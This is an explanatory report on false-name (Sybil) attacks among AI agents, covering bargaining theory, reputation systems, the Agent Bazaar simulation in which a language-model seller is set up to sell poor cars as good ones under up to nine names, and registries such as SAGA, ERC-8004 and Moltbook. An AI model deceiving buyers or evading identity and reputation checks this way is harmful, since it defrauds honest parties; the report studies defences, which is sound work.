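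The Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction of how bargainers divide money, shows where the advantage comes from. It selects the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains. If two parties divide 1, the product $x(1-x)$ is largest when each receives 1/2. If one controller appears as two parties and receives $y$ in total, the product becomes

$$(1-y)\left(\frac{y}{2}\right)^2,$$

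which is largest at $y = 2/3$. The controller's gain counts twice because it appears under two names.

Another explanation is that each party has a "right to talk", a chance to make proposals, and a pair that merges has one right instead of two. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, examined a three-player game in which two players received about 1.135 each when separate and 1.125 each when merged. When he let groups make proposals in proportion to their size, the merged players received 1.167 each. But a controller could exploit this rule by claiming more members than it has.

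*Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) describes a range of solutions in which the bargaining power of a group with $c$ members is proportional to $c^\alpha$. Suppose a check shows that two names belong to one controller, who faces one honest agent. If $\alpha = 0$, the two names count as one party and receive 50% of the total. If $\alpha = 1$, they still receive 66.7%. Finding the duplicate therefore helps only if the coalition then treats the two names as one party. Two independent companies that negotiate together have a better claim to be treated as two.

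Separate owners can also gain by coordinating. Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* gives an example in which two players bargain with a third over money. The two value extra money less as they get more of it, while the third player does not. Together, the two receive half the money if they bargain separately and one third if one represents both. But they can get two thirds by signing a contract that divides their joint income so that one of them has reason to bargain harder. A check on who controls each player would correctly find that these two are distinct.

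The paradox applies when a deal needs everyone's consent. When members can replace one another, some can instead gain by posing as one agent, as the two translators did.

### Payment and exit

A check just before payment can still keep money from a duplicate. By then each name has to be linked to an account to receive its share, and two names linked to the same account probably have the same controller. Separate accounts prove little, because one company can open several. But the members have already done the work under the old agreement, and they may disagree about how to divide the duplicate's share.

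A false name can also help its controller without collecting money. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (Guo and Conitzer, 2012) gives an example in which agent 1 bids 4 for items A and B together and agent 2 bids 2 for B. Agent 3 wants only A, which it values at 1. If it bids honestly, the separate bids for A and B total 3, and agent 1 wins both items. Agent 3 instead bids 1 for A under one name and 4 for B under another. Both bids win, and agent 3 owes nothing for A because its bid for B already matches agent 1's bid. It then abandons the second name without paying for B and keeps A.

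The same trick works in a coalition. Under the Shapley value, a finder and a translator who need each other receive 50 each from a reward of 100. If the finder also joins under a false name as a second translator, the finder's own share rises to 66.7 and each translator's share is 16.7. Once everyone has signed, the finder withdraws the false name. The finder has gained 16.7, and the real translator does all the translating for 16.7 instead of 50.

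The coalition could recalculate the shares whenever a member leaves, which would restore the 50–50 division in this example. Guo and Conitzer point out three problems with doing this in auctions. An honest bidder may be worse off because somebody else withdrew, the organiser may discover the withdrawal too late, and a cheat can use several names to learn about others' bids and then keep only the most useful name. A deposit that members lose if they withdraw may be too small to deter cheats or so large that it excludes honest participants.

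Guo and Conitzer therefore look for rules under which participants never gain from withdrawal. Such a rule must be false-name-proof, and an honest participant must never benefit when another one joins. The Shapley value fails the second condition because a second translator makes the finder better off. Under a mild condition, a false-name-proof auction of $m$ items can guarantee at most $2/(m+1)$ of the greatest possible value, and this limit falls to $1/m$ if the auction must also resist withdrawal. For two items, the limit falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

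A controller may leave and return under a new name. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites work by Friedman and Resnick on this problem. If new names are easy to get, members have to distrust every newcomer, including honest ones. Friedman and Resnick propose giving each participant a free name that it cannot replace. A coalition that checks controllers at admission can do something similar by keeping the results after members leave.

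### What a test is worth

In an invented example, four identifiers, A, B, C and D, divide 100 equally. A and B know that they are distinct, but C and D have a 0.2 probability of sharing a controller. If a conclusive test showed that they do, the coalition would remove the duplicate and divide the 100 among three members.

If C and D are duplicates, A's share rises from 25 to 33.33. The expected value of the test to A is therefore

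$$0.2 \times \left(\frac{100}{3} - \frac{100}{4}\right) \approx 1.67.$$

The test is worth the same to B, so it is worth 3.33 to the two of them together. If it costs 2, either of them would lose 0.33 on average by buying it alone. If they share the cost equally, each pays 1 and gains a net 0.67 on average. Each would prefer the other to pay for the whole test, so they need to agree in advance on how to split the cost.

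At this price, A and B should buy the test together if the probability of a duplicate is above 0.12, and either should buy it alone only if the probability is above 0.24. If the test finds only 60% of duplicates, its value to both falls to 2, which just covers its cost.

The coalition could instead deduct the cost from the reward before dividing it. A and B would then each gain 1.13 on average. But if C and D are distinct, each receives 24.50 instead of 25 and gets nothing in return. They may object for that reason alone, so an objection is weak evidence that they are duplicates.

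The test moves money from a cheat to honest members but doesn't increase what the coalition earns, so it benefits the coalition as a whole only if the prospect of a test deters cheating or prevents other losses. Removing a duplicate does little to deter cheating, because a cheat that is caught still receives 33.33, the same as it would have with one name. If the coalition tests half the time, a cheat gains 8.33 on average. To remove that gain, the coalition would have to keep a deposit of at least 16.67 from anyone it catches. If it tests 90% of the time, a deposit of about 1.85 is enough.

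### Who runs the test and who sees the result

The members only need to know whether two names have the same controller. A checker may need to see identity documents or contracts to find this out, but it doesn't have to share them with rival companies. *InterSAGE* lets agents check each other directly or use a relay that stores the results of earlier checks. The relay saves work, but it can learn which agents are dealing with each other, and the agents have to trust its stored results.

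Reporting a suspicion can do harm even if it later proves false. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) found that giving language-model agents trust scores changed how they judged one another's offers in negotiations. Some proposers stopped seeking the votes of agents with low scores. Some agents told to bargain hard rejected offers from low-scoring partners even when accepting would have been better than no deal. A coalition that circulates an uncertain result about C and D may therefore exclude an honest company from the bargaining.

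The checker also needs supervision. In the illustration, a cheat would gain 16.67 if the checker let its duplicate pass, more than eight times the cost of the test. A and B would each gain 8.33 if the checker wrongly declared that C and D had the same controller, and an honest company would lose its share. The checker should therefore receive the same fee whatever it finds, and a member that it rejects should be able to ask for a second opinion. A second checker that relies on the same records helps little, because it will tend to repeat the same mistakes. Douceur's argument for a central authority does not solve this problem, since the members still have to decide whether to trust the authority.

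### A distinct partner may still break the deal

Checking who controls each name cannot show whether a partner will do its work or honour the agreed shares. Even if C and D belong to different companies, C may leave after the others have done their part. A coalition can reduce that risk by paying in stages or holding deposits, even if it doesn't know who controls each name. These measures do not stop a duplicate that does its work on time from collecting a second share.

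Trust doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, some agents rejected proposals from partners with high trust scores because they considered the terms too poor. A coalition can look at a partner's past dealings to judge whether it will keep a deal, but a controller that can change its name can avoid being linked to a bad record.

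## One AI seller trades under many names

In an online market, a buyer may know little about a seller except its ratings, so a dishonest seller can gain by abandoning a bad record and starting over under a new name. Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated such a market in *Agent Bazaar*, with language models as the buyers and sellers. They call it the Lemon Market, after the economist George Akerlof's analysis of used-car sales, in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"). One dishonest seller in the simulation traded under up to nine names.

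### How the market works

Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. The seller knows whether each car is poor, fair, good or mint, and writes a description. Each round, a buyer sees the descriptions, prices and seller reputations for up to five randomly chosen listings, and can bid on one or pass. A mint car is worth $50,000 to the buyer and a poor one $5,000, so a buyer who pays $45,000 for a poor car advertised as mint loses $40,000.

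After a purchase, the buyer learns the true quality and upvotes the seller, downvotes it, or abstains. A seller's reputation is the share of upvotes among the last ten votes it received, and every new name starts at 0.8.

The dishonest seller controls 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the 12 names. It has only poor cars and advertises them as better ones. Its listings use five writing styles, from formal to casual, so that they don't look alike. When a name's reputation falls below 0.3, the seller replaces it with a new name whose reputation starts at 0.8.

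All the sellers ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Karten and colleagues tried Gemini, Claude Sonnet and GPT models as buyers and ran each setting three times. They measured the dishonest seller's share of revenue, the number of bids, the sellers' reputations and the buyers' gains or losses.

The experimenters fixed the number of names before each run and set the writing styles and the rule for replacing a spoiled name, so the selling agent did not choose to use several identities. The results show what can happen when somebody sets up an agent to cheat this way, but they are not evidence that a model would open extra accounts on its own.

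### What the buyers noticed

With three false names, the dishonest seller took less than 5% of revenue whichever model the buyers used. With nine, it took 10% to 17%, and the Claude and GPT buyers lost more to it than the Gemini buyers. The buyers still avoided most of the fraudulent listings, since the nine names made up three quarters of the sellers but took a much smaller share of revenue.

Buyers also traded less, with bids falling from about ten per round with three false names to six with nine. Karten and colleagues attribute this to buyers declining to bid on suspicious listings, but a shortage of honest listings probably contributed, because the market always has twelve sellers and more false names leave fewer honest ones. If each seller has one listing and nine sellers are fraudulent, a buyer who sees five listings finds no honest one about 16% of the time, which can't happen with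 three fraudulent sellers.

Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations, while the false names' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. The buyers did not use this difference systematically.

The results measure resistance to fraudulent listings more than resistance to duplication. The experiment did not test whether buyers can tell that two sellers are the same, because the market hid sellers' names and buyers could only bid or pass. A buyer could reject every listing from the nine false names without suspecting that one seller controlled them all. Karten and colleagues also report no comparison with nine independent dishonest sellers, who might have done similar harm if they too could replace their names.

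### Instructions and training for buyers

Karten and colleagues then gave buyers instructions called the Skeptical Guardian. The instructions list the usual price range for each quality, warn that some sellers lie, and tell the buyer to weigh the description against the seller's reputation and the buyer's own past purchases. When the dishonest seller used six false names and the buyers were Gemini models, the instructions reduced that seller's share of revenue by roughly 30%. Trading volume stayed about the same, and the buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even.

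The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher score. Detecting fraudulent sellers made up 40% of the score, and the buyer's gains from trade and the health of the market made up 30% each. The trained buyer shared the market with eleven untrained ones. The number of false names rose from three to about seven as the trained buyer improved.

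With training, the model's detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, and its rate of buying from false names was 11%. The gain is small because the untrained model already did well, although the trained model faced more false names by the end. The trained model's rate of buying from honest sellers varied between 17% and 33%, so it stayed cautious but kept trading.

### Dropping a spoiled name

In *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2007) call it whitewashing when a participant with a poor reputation starts again under a new name. In the Lemon Market, whitewashing raises a seller's reputation from below 0.3 to 0.8. Honest newcomers also have a reputation of 0.8, so a buyer can't tell them from whitewashers by their scores.

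An entry fee can make whitewashing unprofitable. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, illustrates this with a game in which random pairs of players meet repeatedly. Each earns 1 if both cooperate, and a player who cheats a cooperating partner earns 2. Players cooperate only with those who have a good reputation, and a cheat loses its own. If it can return under a new name, it gains 1 by cheating and pays the fee $f$ in the next round. Suppose players value a payment in the next round at $\delta$ times the same payment now. Cheating then doesn't pay if

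$$\delta f \ge 1.$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, the fee must be at least 1.11. An honest player expects to earn 10 in total from cooperating, so it would still join, but it would give up about a ninth of that because other players might cheat.

The fee has to match what a dishonest seller can earn under one name before that name becomes worthless. In the Lemon Market, a single sale can bring in $40,000 more than the car is worth, and a seller can make several such sales under one name before its reputation falls below 0.3. A fee large enough to deter this would exclude most honest sellers.

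### False names that vouch for one another

Only buyers vote in the Lemon Market, and the dishonest seller controls none of them. If it also ran some of the buyers, it could vote for itself. Any system that accepts feedback from unverified accounts has this weakness, including the client feedback system in ERC-8004, a registry standard for AI agents.

In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) examined whether a better way of calculating reputation could solve the problem. They represented a network as a graph in which each participant is a node and each arrow shows how much one participant trusts another. A reputation function uses the graph to give each participant a score. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of arrows and not on who the participants are. PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, is symmetric.

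Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric function can prevent participants from gaining by adding false names. To see why, suppose agent B ranks below agent A. B creates enough false names to copy the whole network, including the arrows between agents. The copy has the same structure as the original, so a symmetric function must give A and A's copy the same score. B controls A's copy, so B now has a name that ranks level with A. Loiseau notes that the impossibility holds even if a participant may add only one false name.

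An asymmetric function can do better by starting from a participant the observer already trusts, usually the observer itself. One such method, max-flow, treats each arrow as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust. A participant's score is the largest flow that can reach it from the observer. If at most 5 units can reach agent B, no false name behind B can score more than 5, because all its trust must come through B.

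B may still be able to improve its rank by lowering another participant's score. Suppose the observer trusts B with 2 units and C with 1, and B trusts C with 2. C's score is 3, because it also receives the 2 units that flow through B. If B withdraws its trust, C's score falls to 1 and B overtakes it. A method called PathRank avoids this by scoring participants on the shortest chain of trust from the observer, where a stronger link counts as shorter. B's false names are always further away than B, and nobody closer than B depends on a chain through B.

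Both methods assume that the observer already trusts somebody, which may not be true in a coalition of strangers. The scores also differ between observers, so a coalition that pays everyone from one reward would have to agree on whose scores to use.

Even a function that meets Cheng and Friedman's standard does not show that two names are distinct. Under max-flow, ten false names behind B can each score 5. If a coalition admits every name that scores at least 5 and pays each an equal share, all ten get in and B collects ten extra payments.

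### Networks where agents work for one another

*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by adding up the scores of all the attacker's names. The paper studies networks such as file sharing, where agents work for one another without pay and give priority to those with a good reputation. Each agent calculates its own scores for the others from the work it has received and from what they report.

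Suppose an agent translates 10 pages for an honest member. It then opens ten accounts, and each reports having translated 10 pages for the agent. Under max-flow, every account scores 10 with the honest member. The agent's eleven names have a combined score of 110 for 10 pages of real work, and ten more accounts would add another 100.

Stannat and colleagues call an attack strongly beneficial if the attacker's names can together obtain work from honest agents without doing any real work for them, or if the ratio of work obtained to real work done grows without limit as the attacker adds names. Seuken and Parkes had earlier argued that a wide class of reputation systems lets attackers gain without doing any work in return. Stannat and colleagues point out that this argument leaves out the work the attacker did to earn trust in the first place.

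With the cost included, they prove that a strongly beneficial attack exists whenever a system has three properties:

- An agent that has dealt with nobody does not affect anyone's score.
- Apart from the observer, agents in the same position receive the same score.
- Working for an agent who is connected to the observer earns a positive score, and this score does not fall when somebody else works for the same agent.

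The proof uses the same attack as the translation example, and assumes that each false name scores highly enough to receive work. The properties seem reasonable, and existing systems such as BarterCast have them. A chain of false names, each claiming to have worked for the one before, can have a similar effect.

Stannat and colleagues then give conditions that together prevent strongly beneficial attacks on reputation:

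- An agent can have a positive score only if a chain of work connects it to the observer.
- An agent's score is at most the sum of what it would receive through each chain separately.
- Trust passed along a chain cannot exceed that of its weakest link.
- The total score of a chain of false names stays finite however long the chain becomes.
- False names that all claim to have worked for the same agent cannot score more in total than one of them would alone.

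In the example, the last condition limits the ten accounts to a combined score of 10. The agent's total is then 20, still twice what it earned honestly. Stannat and colleagues accept this gain because an attacker who wants unlimited work from the network must also contribute unlimited work. However, in a coalition that divides a fixed reward, a cheating agent may only need to double its score.

The condition also penalises honest agents. If ten independent translators worked for the same client, they would have to share a score of 10.

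Limiting scores limits the work an attacker can obtain only if the scores reflect how much work agents will actually receive. For example, in a version of PageRank that starts from the observer, no score can exceed 1, but an attacker can still obtain far more work than it contributes by adding one false name and reporting huge amounts of work in both directions between itself and that name.

In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) also try to limit the gain from false names instead of preventing it. They conjecture that no reputation system can be widely applicable, work without a trusted party and resist Sybil attacks all at once.

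### When a modest cost is enough

A network can also pay for work in its own currency, often called scrip. In *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009), Kash, Friedman and Halpern study a network where every service costs one unit of scrip. In each round, one agent requests a service and the network picks a provider at random from the volunteers. An agent with three names has three chances of being picked, so it earns scrip faster and is less often unable to pay for a service.

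The benefit runs out once the agent can pay for nearly everything it wants. Let $r$ be an agent's chance of earning a unit in a round when it volunteers, divided by its chance of needing to spend one. If it volunteers whenever it has fewer than $k$ units, it can pay for a fraction

$$\frac{r - r^{k+1}}{1 - r^{k+1}}$$

of the services it requests, or $k/(k+1)$ if $r = 1$. The table uses $k = 10$ and assumes that the chance of earning rises in proportion to the number of names, which is roughly true when there are many other volunteers.

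| Names | Share of requests paid for, if $r = 0.5$ with one name | Gain from the last name | Share of requests paid for, if $r = 1$ with one name | Gain from the last name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | – | 90.9% | – |
| 2 | 90.9% | 40.9 points | 99.95% | 9.0 points |
| 3 | 99.4% | 8.5 points | almost 100% | less than 0.1 points |

Suppose a name costs 10% of the value of an agent's requests. The agent that starts with enough work would not buy an extra name, and the one short of work would buy only one. Kash and colleagues conclude that a modest cost will often be enough to limit extra names if few agents are short of work. The system could impose this cost by making an agent solve a computing puzzle for each new name.

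They recommend imposing the cost early because, as more agents use false names, those with one name are picked less often and gain more from adding a second. False names can also make the system collapse. If agents have too much money on average, nobody needs to work and the network stops providing services, and false names lower the amount at which this happens. In one example, the limit is slightly more than 10.25 units per agent. If a fifth of the agents add one false name each, the system already collapses at 9.5 units, which would otherwise be close to the best amount.

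Kash and colleagues assume that prices are fixed and that new names receive no free money. Their result also depends on an agent doing a job for every unit it earns, whichever name it uses. An agent that uses a false name in a scrip network takes work from others, but the customer still gets the service. Deterring false names may require a much larger fee in a coalition that divides a fixed reward. In the earlier coalition of five, the fee was more than 13% of the reward.

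### Ranking agents by use and performance

Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a ranking for markets where AI agents hire one another. Agents report how often they called each other and how well the work went. The ranking, AgentRank-UC, calculates a usage score $x$ from the number of calls and a competence score $y$ from the results, both in a similar way to PageRank. It combines them as

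$$r_j \propto x_j^{\,p}\, y_j^{\,1-p},$$

where $p$ sets the importance of usage.

They tested it in a simulation with a clique of 5 to 10 false agents that mostly called one another. These agents were mediocre, and slightly slower and riskier than average. The table gives the range of results across three types of task.

| Ranking method | Clique's share of the total score | Average competence of the ten highest-ranked other agents |
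|---|---|---|
| Usage only | 0.14–0.17 | 0.77–0.83 |
| AgentRank-UC | 0.11–0.12 | 0.81–0.85 |
| Competence only | 0.08–0.09 | 0.82–0.86 |
| Observed success rate | 0.06–0.07 | 0.87–0.88 |

AgentRank-UC gave the clique less weight than ranking by usage alone did, but more than ranking by competence alone, so including usage made this attack more effective. Krishanamachari and Rajesh argue that usage would be more valuable in a real market, where performance data would be sparser and less reliable than in the simulation.

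They also prove an upper limit on the clique's score, but it is too loose to offer much protection. Suppose ten of 100 agents belong to the clique and hold a tenth of the competence score. If usage and competence count equally and the calculation follows calls 85% of the time, a typical setting for PageRank, the limit is about 89% of the total score.

The defence assumes that false agents perform poorly and that the performance reports are true. In the simulation, the results of each call depended on the agent's real ability, even when one member of the clique called another. A real clique could report successes that never happened. Krishanamachari and Rajesh propose auditing 1% to 5% of the reported relationships in each period, partly by comparing the caller's records with those of the agent it called, but the records will match if one controller keeps both sets.

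A capable agent could also trade under several names without lying about its work. If it does good work under every name, a ranking based on competence will favour them all. Each new name also receives a small baseline score so that newcomers can find work, so an agent with ten names receives ten. Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest giving verified agents a higher baseline and increasing the influence of unverified ones only gradually. This limits duplicates only if the verification establishes who controls each agent.

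## Registries of AI agents and the people behind them

A coalition can treat two agents as one party only if it knows who controls them. A registry of agents could keep that information, but its reliability depends on the checks made when an agent joins. Some registries admit an agent only through a registered user, while others let anyone add an entry.

### SAGA: agents that belong to users

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) presents a registry for agents that run on people's own devices and contact one another, for example to arrange a meeting. A central operator, called the Provider, keeps a list of users and a list of agents. Registration has two stages.

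1. The user opens an account under an email address, sets a password and submits a certificate for a signing key. An outside identity service confirms that the user is human, and the Provider checks that the address has no account yet.
2. The user logs in and registers an agent, signing its keys and network details. The Provider checks that no other agent has the same identifier or network details, then signs the entry.

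An agent's identifier combines the user's email address with a name for the agent, as in "alice@company.com:calendar_agent". The user decides which other agents may contact the agent. To make contact, an approved agent gets a one-time key from the Provider and exchanges it for a token that expires after a set time or number of requests.

Only users can register agents, so an agent that copies itself can't register the copy. The copy can use its parent's keys, but it then appears under the parent's identifier and has only the parent's permissions. In a coalition that pays each identifier an equal share, the parent and the copy would receive one share between them.

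This protection depends on the user's password and signing key staying secret. The human check happens only when the user opens the account, so an agent that later found the password and key on the user's computer could register its copy as a second agent. Syros and colleagues assume that nobody steals these credentials. Even if somebody did, both agents' identifiers would start with the same email address, so other members could see that they belong to one user.

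Syros and colleagues also claim that SAGA prevents Sybil attacks, because every agent must register under a unique identifier. But this requirement ensures only that the identifiers differ. A person with two email addresses could open two accounts and pass the human check twice, because the outside service certifies that each user is human but the design doesn't require it to check whether that person has registered before.

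The researchers tested SAGA against eight attacks, none of which covers this case. In the closest one, an agent tries to register copies of itself but fails the human check. The researchers assumed attackers could not pass that check, so this result follows from their assumption.

An email address is also weak evidence that a user is new. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) warn in *Personhood credentials* that email addresses, phone numbers and even hardware security keys are so easy to obtain that they can't show that two users are different people.

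*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) describes the same weakness in networks such as Duniter, where existing members certify new ones. One person can complete the required steps for one identity and then for another, and the network can't distinguish this from two people completing them once each. The paper suggests holding events that everyone attends at the same time, which would apply Douceur's simultaneous tests to people instead of computers.

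SAGA could tell users apart if its identity service gave each person only one account. The service would then be the kind of trusted authority that Douceur considered necessary for large networks.

### ERC-8004: open to anyone

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for agent registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public databases that many computers maintain together. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, reports that people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025. The standard defines three registries:

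- **Identity.** Anyone can create an entry by paying a transaction fee. The entry is a numbered token with an owner, and it can point to a file that describes the agent and how to contact it.
- **Reputation.** Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and the operators whom the owner has authorised. A rating is a number, with optional labels and an optional link to evidence such as a payment receipt.
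- **Validation.** An agent can ask a chosen checker to examine a piece of work, for example by running the task again. The checker returns a score from 0 to 100.

By September 2026, according to Singh, the first two registries were running on more than twenty networks, but the developers had withdrawn the Validation Registry to rework it.

An identity entry proves that its owner controls a particular blockchain account. According to the specification on Ethereum's website, the entry is also verifiably linked to its description file, but there is no guarantee that the advertised abilities work or are harmless. The entry does not show that a program is running, or that the owner has no other entries. An owner can also sell the entry together with the agent's reputation, so a coalition that checks a member at admission should check again for a change of owner before paying that member.

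*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 173,473 registered agents in the identity and reputation records collected from three networks up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description file and at least one listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents owned by the top 1% of accounts | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
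| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal of flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most entries therefore do not lead to a usable agent. Many were registered in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 entries, nearly half of the total there, and the largest created 182. Across the three networks, 98,702 agents had usable descriptions, but only 14,530 distinct descriptions appeared among them. A shared description may mean that one controller registered many agents, or that many customers of one platform used its template.

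The list of owners can mislead a coalition in two ways. One controller can register each agent from a new account, so different owners on the list may be the same person. One account can also hold entries for many people, so a coalition that treated each owner as one controller could wrongly merge unrelated agents. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 entries and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Another platform, Olas, held 605 entries in a shared account, each linked to a different service.

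Ratings have a similar problem. The rules stop owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account. To detect this, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's account got its first funds and flagged groups with a common source. A common source suggests that one person controls the accounts but doesn't prove it, because an exchange or a platform may send the first funds to many unrelated customers. The percentage for BNB Smart Chain is also based on only 76 reviewers, who posted more than 29,000 ratings.

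False ratings cost very little. On each network, one top rating was enough to raise the median agent's average above 90 out of 100. On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of that rating. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each network had neither a payment receipt nor a link to a task. An earlier draft of the standard required clients to get an agent's permission before rating it, but an owner could have given permission to their own false reviewers.

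Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each controller instead of each account, by grouping accounts that share a source of funds or a verified identity. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes limits on the trust that agents extend to one another. With these limits, an agent can't use false names to increase the total trust that honest agents extend to it and those names combined, much as in the max-flow method for reputation.

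### How many people were behind Moltbook's agents

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. In late January 2026 it advertised 1.5 million registered agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reported that the site's database listed only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each.

Researchers at Wiz, a security company, got these figures by reading Moltbook's database directly. While browsing the site as ordinary visitors, they found a database key in the code sent to every browser. Such keys are safe to publish if the database restricts what they can access, but Moltbook had set no restrictions. The researchers used error messages and a query tool to find the tables' names, including one that listed the owners. They reported the problem on 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last gap early the next day.

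The 17,000 owners are accounts, and Wiz did not verify that each belonged to a different person, so there may have been fewer people and more agents per person. The average also doesn't show how the agents were distributed among owners. The site didn't limit the rate of registration, so anyone could have registered millions of agents with a simple program, and a few owners may account for most of them.

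A registered agent did not have to be an AI, since a person could post as one by sending the right request to the site. Fortune (2026) quoted Gal Nagli of Wiz describing the network as "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The database figures support his point about fleets, but they don't show how many posts people wrote.

If Moltbook had divided money equally among its agents, an owner with one agent would have received about 1/88 of what they would have received if the money had been divided equally among owners. Paying each owner the same amount would have fixed this only until people started opening more owner accounts.

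The database also contained the secret key of every agent, and anyone who had an agent's key could act as that agent. While the keys were exposed, even an accurate list of owners would not have shown who was controlling the agents.

### Proving uniqueness without giving a name

Adler and colleagues propose a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person who has received no other credential from the same issuer. A government could, for example, issue one to everybody with a tax number. The issuer checks at enrolment that the person has not enrolled before. At least one step has to take place offline, such as appearing in person or having a physical document checked, so that an AI system can't enrol by itself.

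When the person later joins an online service, their device sends a pseudonym and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In one common design, the device holds a secret $s$ and calculates the pseudonym as

$$p = H(s, \text{service}),$$

where $H$ is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse. The proof shows that $p$ comes from a secret that the issuer has certified, but not from which one.

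The same person always gets the same pseudonym at the same service, so the service will detect a second registration. The person gets a different pseudonym at another service. Adler and colleagues require that nobody can link the two pseudonyms, even if the issuer and both services share their records.

A coalition could use its own name in place of the service's. If two members then submitted the same pseudonym, the others would know that both had used the same credential, but not whose it was.

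A service can also allow a limited number of accounts per person. To allow three, it can accept the pseudonyms

$$p_j = H(s, \text{service}, j), \qquad j = 1, 2, 3.$$

Adler and colleagues suggest that a website could let each person hold three accounts that nobody can link to one another. Such a policy may suit a discussion forum, but it would let one person collect three shares of a coalition's reward. A coalition should therefore require all of a person's agents to use the same pseudonym and decide how many of those agents may join.

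Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers, so that no single organisation can decide who gets access to online services. The limit of one credential per person then applies to each issuer separately, so somebody who enrols with two issuers can pass as two people. That does little harm on a large platform, but a small coalition should accept credentials from only one issuer, even though this excludes people who don't have a credential from that issuer.

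### Agents that carry proof of a human

World, a crypto project co-founded by Sam Altman, issues a credential called World ID to people who pass a biometric check. In March 2026 it launched a test version of AgentKit, which extends the credential to agents. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* explains that a verified person can delegate their World ID to an agent. The agent can then prove that a unique person is behind it without revealing who that person is.

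One person may delegate their World ID to several agents. According to a report on the website of the crypto exchange MEXC, sites can recognise that these agents belong to the same person and set limits per person. A few such limits are already in use:

- **Free trials.** In AgentKit's trial mode, each person gets three free uses before their agents have to pay. Emelia's *World AgentKit Explained* gives the example of a ticket scalper with 100 agents, who would still get only three.
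- **Limited goods.** World offered 500 hats that people could order through their agents, with a limit of one per verified person. The crypto news site Unchained reports that buyers in the United States, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom claimed all 500, and that running extra agents did not let anyone claim more.

The hats were a weak test of the system's security because few people would bother to borrow someone else's World ID to get a second hat.

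Linking each agent to the person behind it suits a coalition better than limiting each person to one agent. If one person controls two agents, the coalition could pay for the work of both but count that person only once in negotiations and votes. If the coalition splits its reward equally, it could pay one share per person instead of one per agent.

### When people and controllers do not match

Proof of a unique person helps divide a reward only if each person corresponds to a different controller. People can break this link by lending or selling their credentials. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the guarantees of systems such as World ID hold only to the extent that credentials can't be resold, shared, or generated by automated agents. Adler and colleagues expect that if services don't limit how often a credential can be used, "authentication farms" will appear, where people pass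 the check and then hand the account to a bot.

Adler and colleagues propose making credentials expire or requiring holders to periodically prove their identity again. This makes it harder to sell a credential permanently, but a paid helper can return for each check. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* points out that even regular in-person events may not stop an attacker who sends a different helper each time.

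Renting a credential is worthwhile only if the extra name brings in more than the rent. Suppose a coalition divides \$10,000 equally among its members. If one of three members adds a false name, that member gains \$1,667, and many people would lend a credential for less than that. In a coalition of a thousand, the gain is about \$10. A credential system may therefore work well for a large platform but fail to protect a small coalition.

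A company with fifty employees could enter fifty agents, each with a different employee's genuine credential, and collect fifty shares. In SAGA, the employees' email addresses might reveal their common employer, but the company could give them addresses at different domains.

A check on people can also mistake two participants for one. Two rival companies might hire the same contractor to run their agents, and the contractor might use one credential for both. The check would then count the companies as one participant, although each decides for its own agent and is paid separately. A coalition of companies has to check the companies and their owners instead of the people who run the agents.

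Linking agents to people also threatens privacy. Flanagan (2026) argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that an agent's requests can reveal more than a person's browsing does. For example, somebody might ask an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A service that could connect all of that person's agents might learn about the condition and the interview.

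Using a separate pseudonym for each service prevents the services from comparing their records, but each service can still link the agents that share a pseudonym. SAGA protects privacy less, because each agent's identifier contains its user's email address. ERC-8004 entries are public, and nobody can delete them from the blockchain.

Some agents have no single person behind them. A fund with thousands of investors may own one, or a blockchain program may hold its registry entry. The platform UniAgent, for example, kept 1,243 ERC-8004 entries in a shared program that linked them to digital assets. A manager could lend a credential to such an agent, but this would show only that a person had approved it, not who received its earnings.

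Joint ownership can also make one controller look like many. If ten people own ten agents together, pool the income and each lend a credential to one agent, the check correctly finds ten different people. A coalition would need to know about the agreement to pool income before it could discover that the agents have a single controller.

### Agent-identity standards in late 2026

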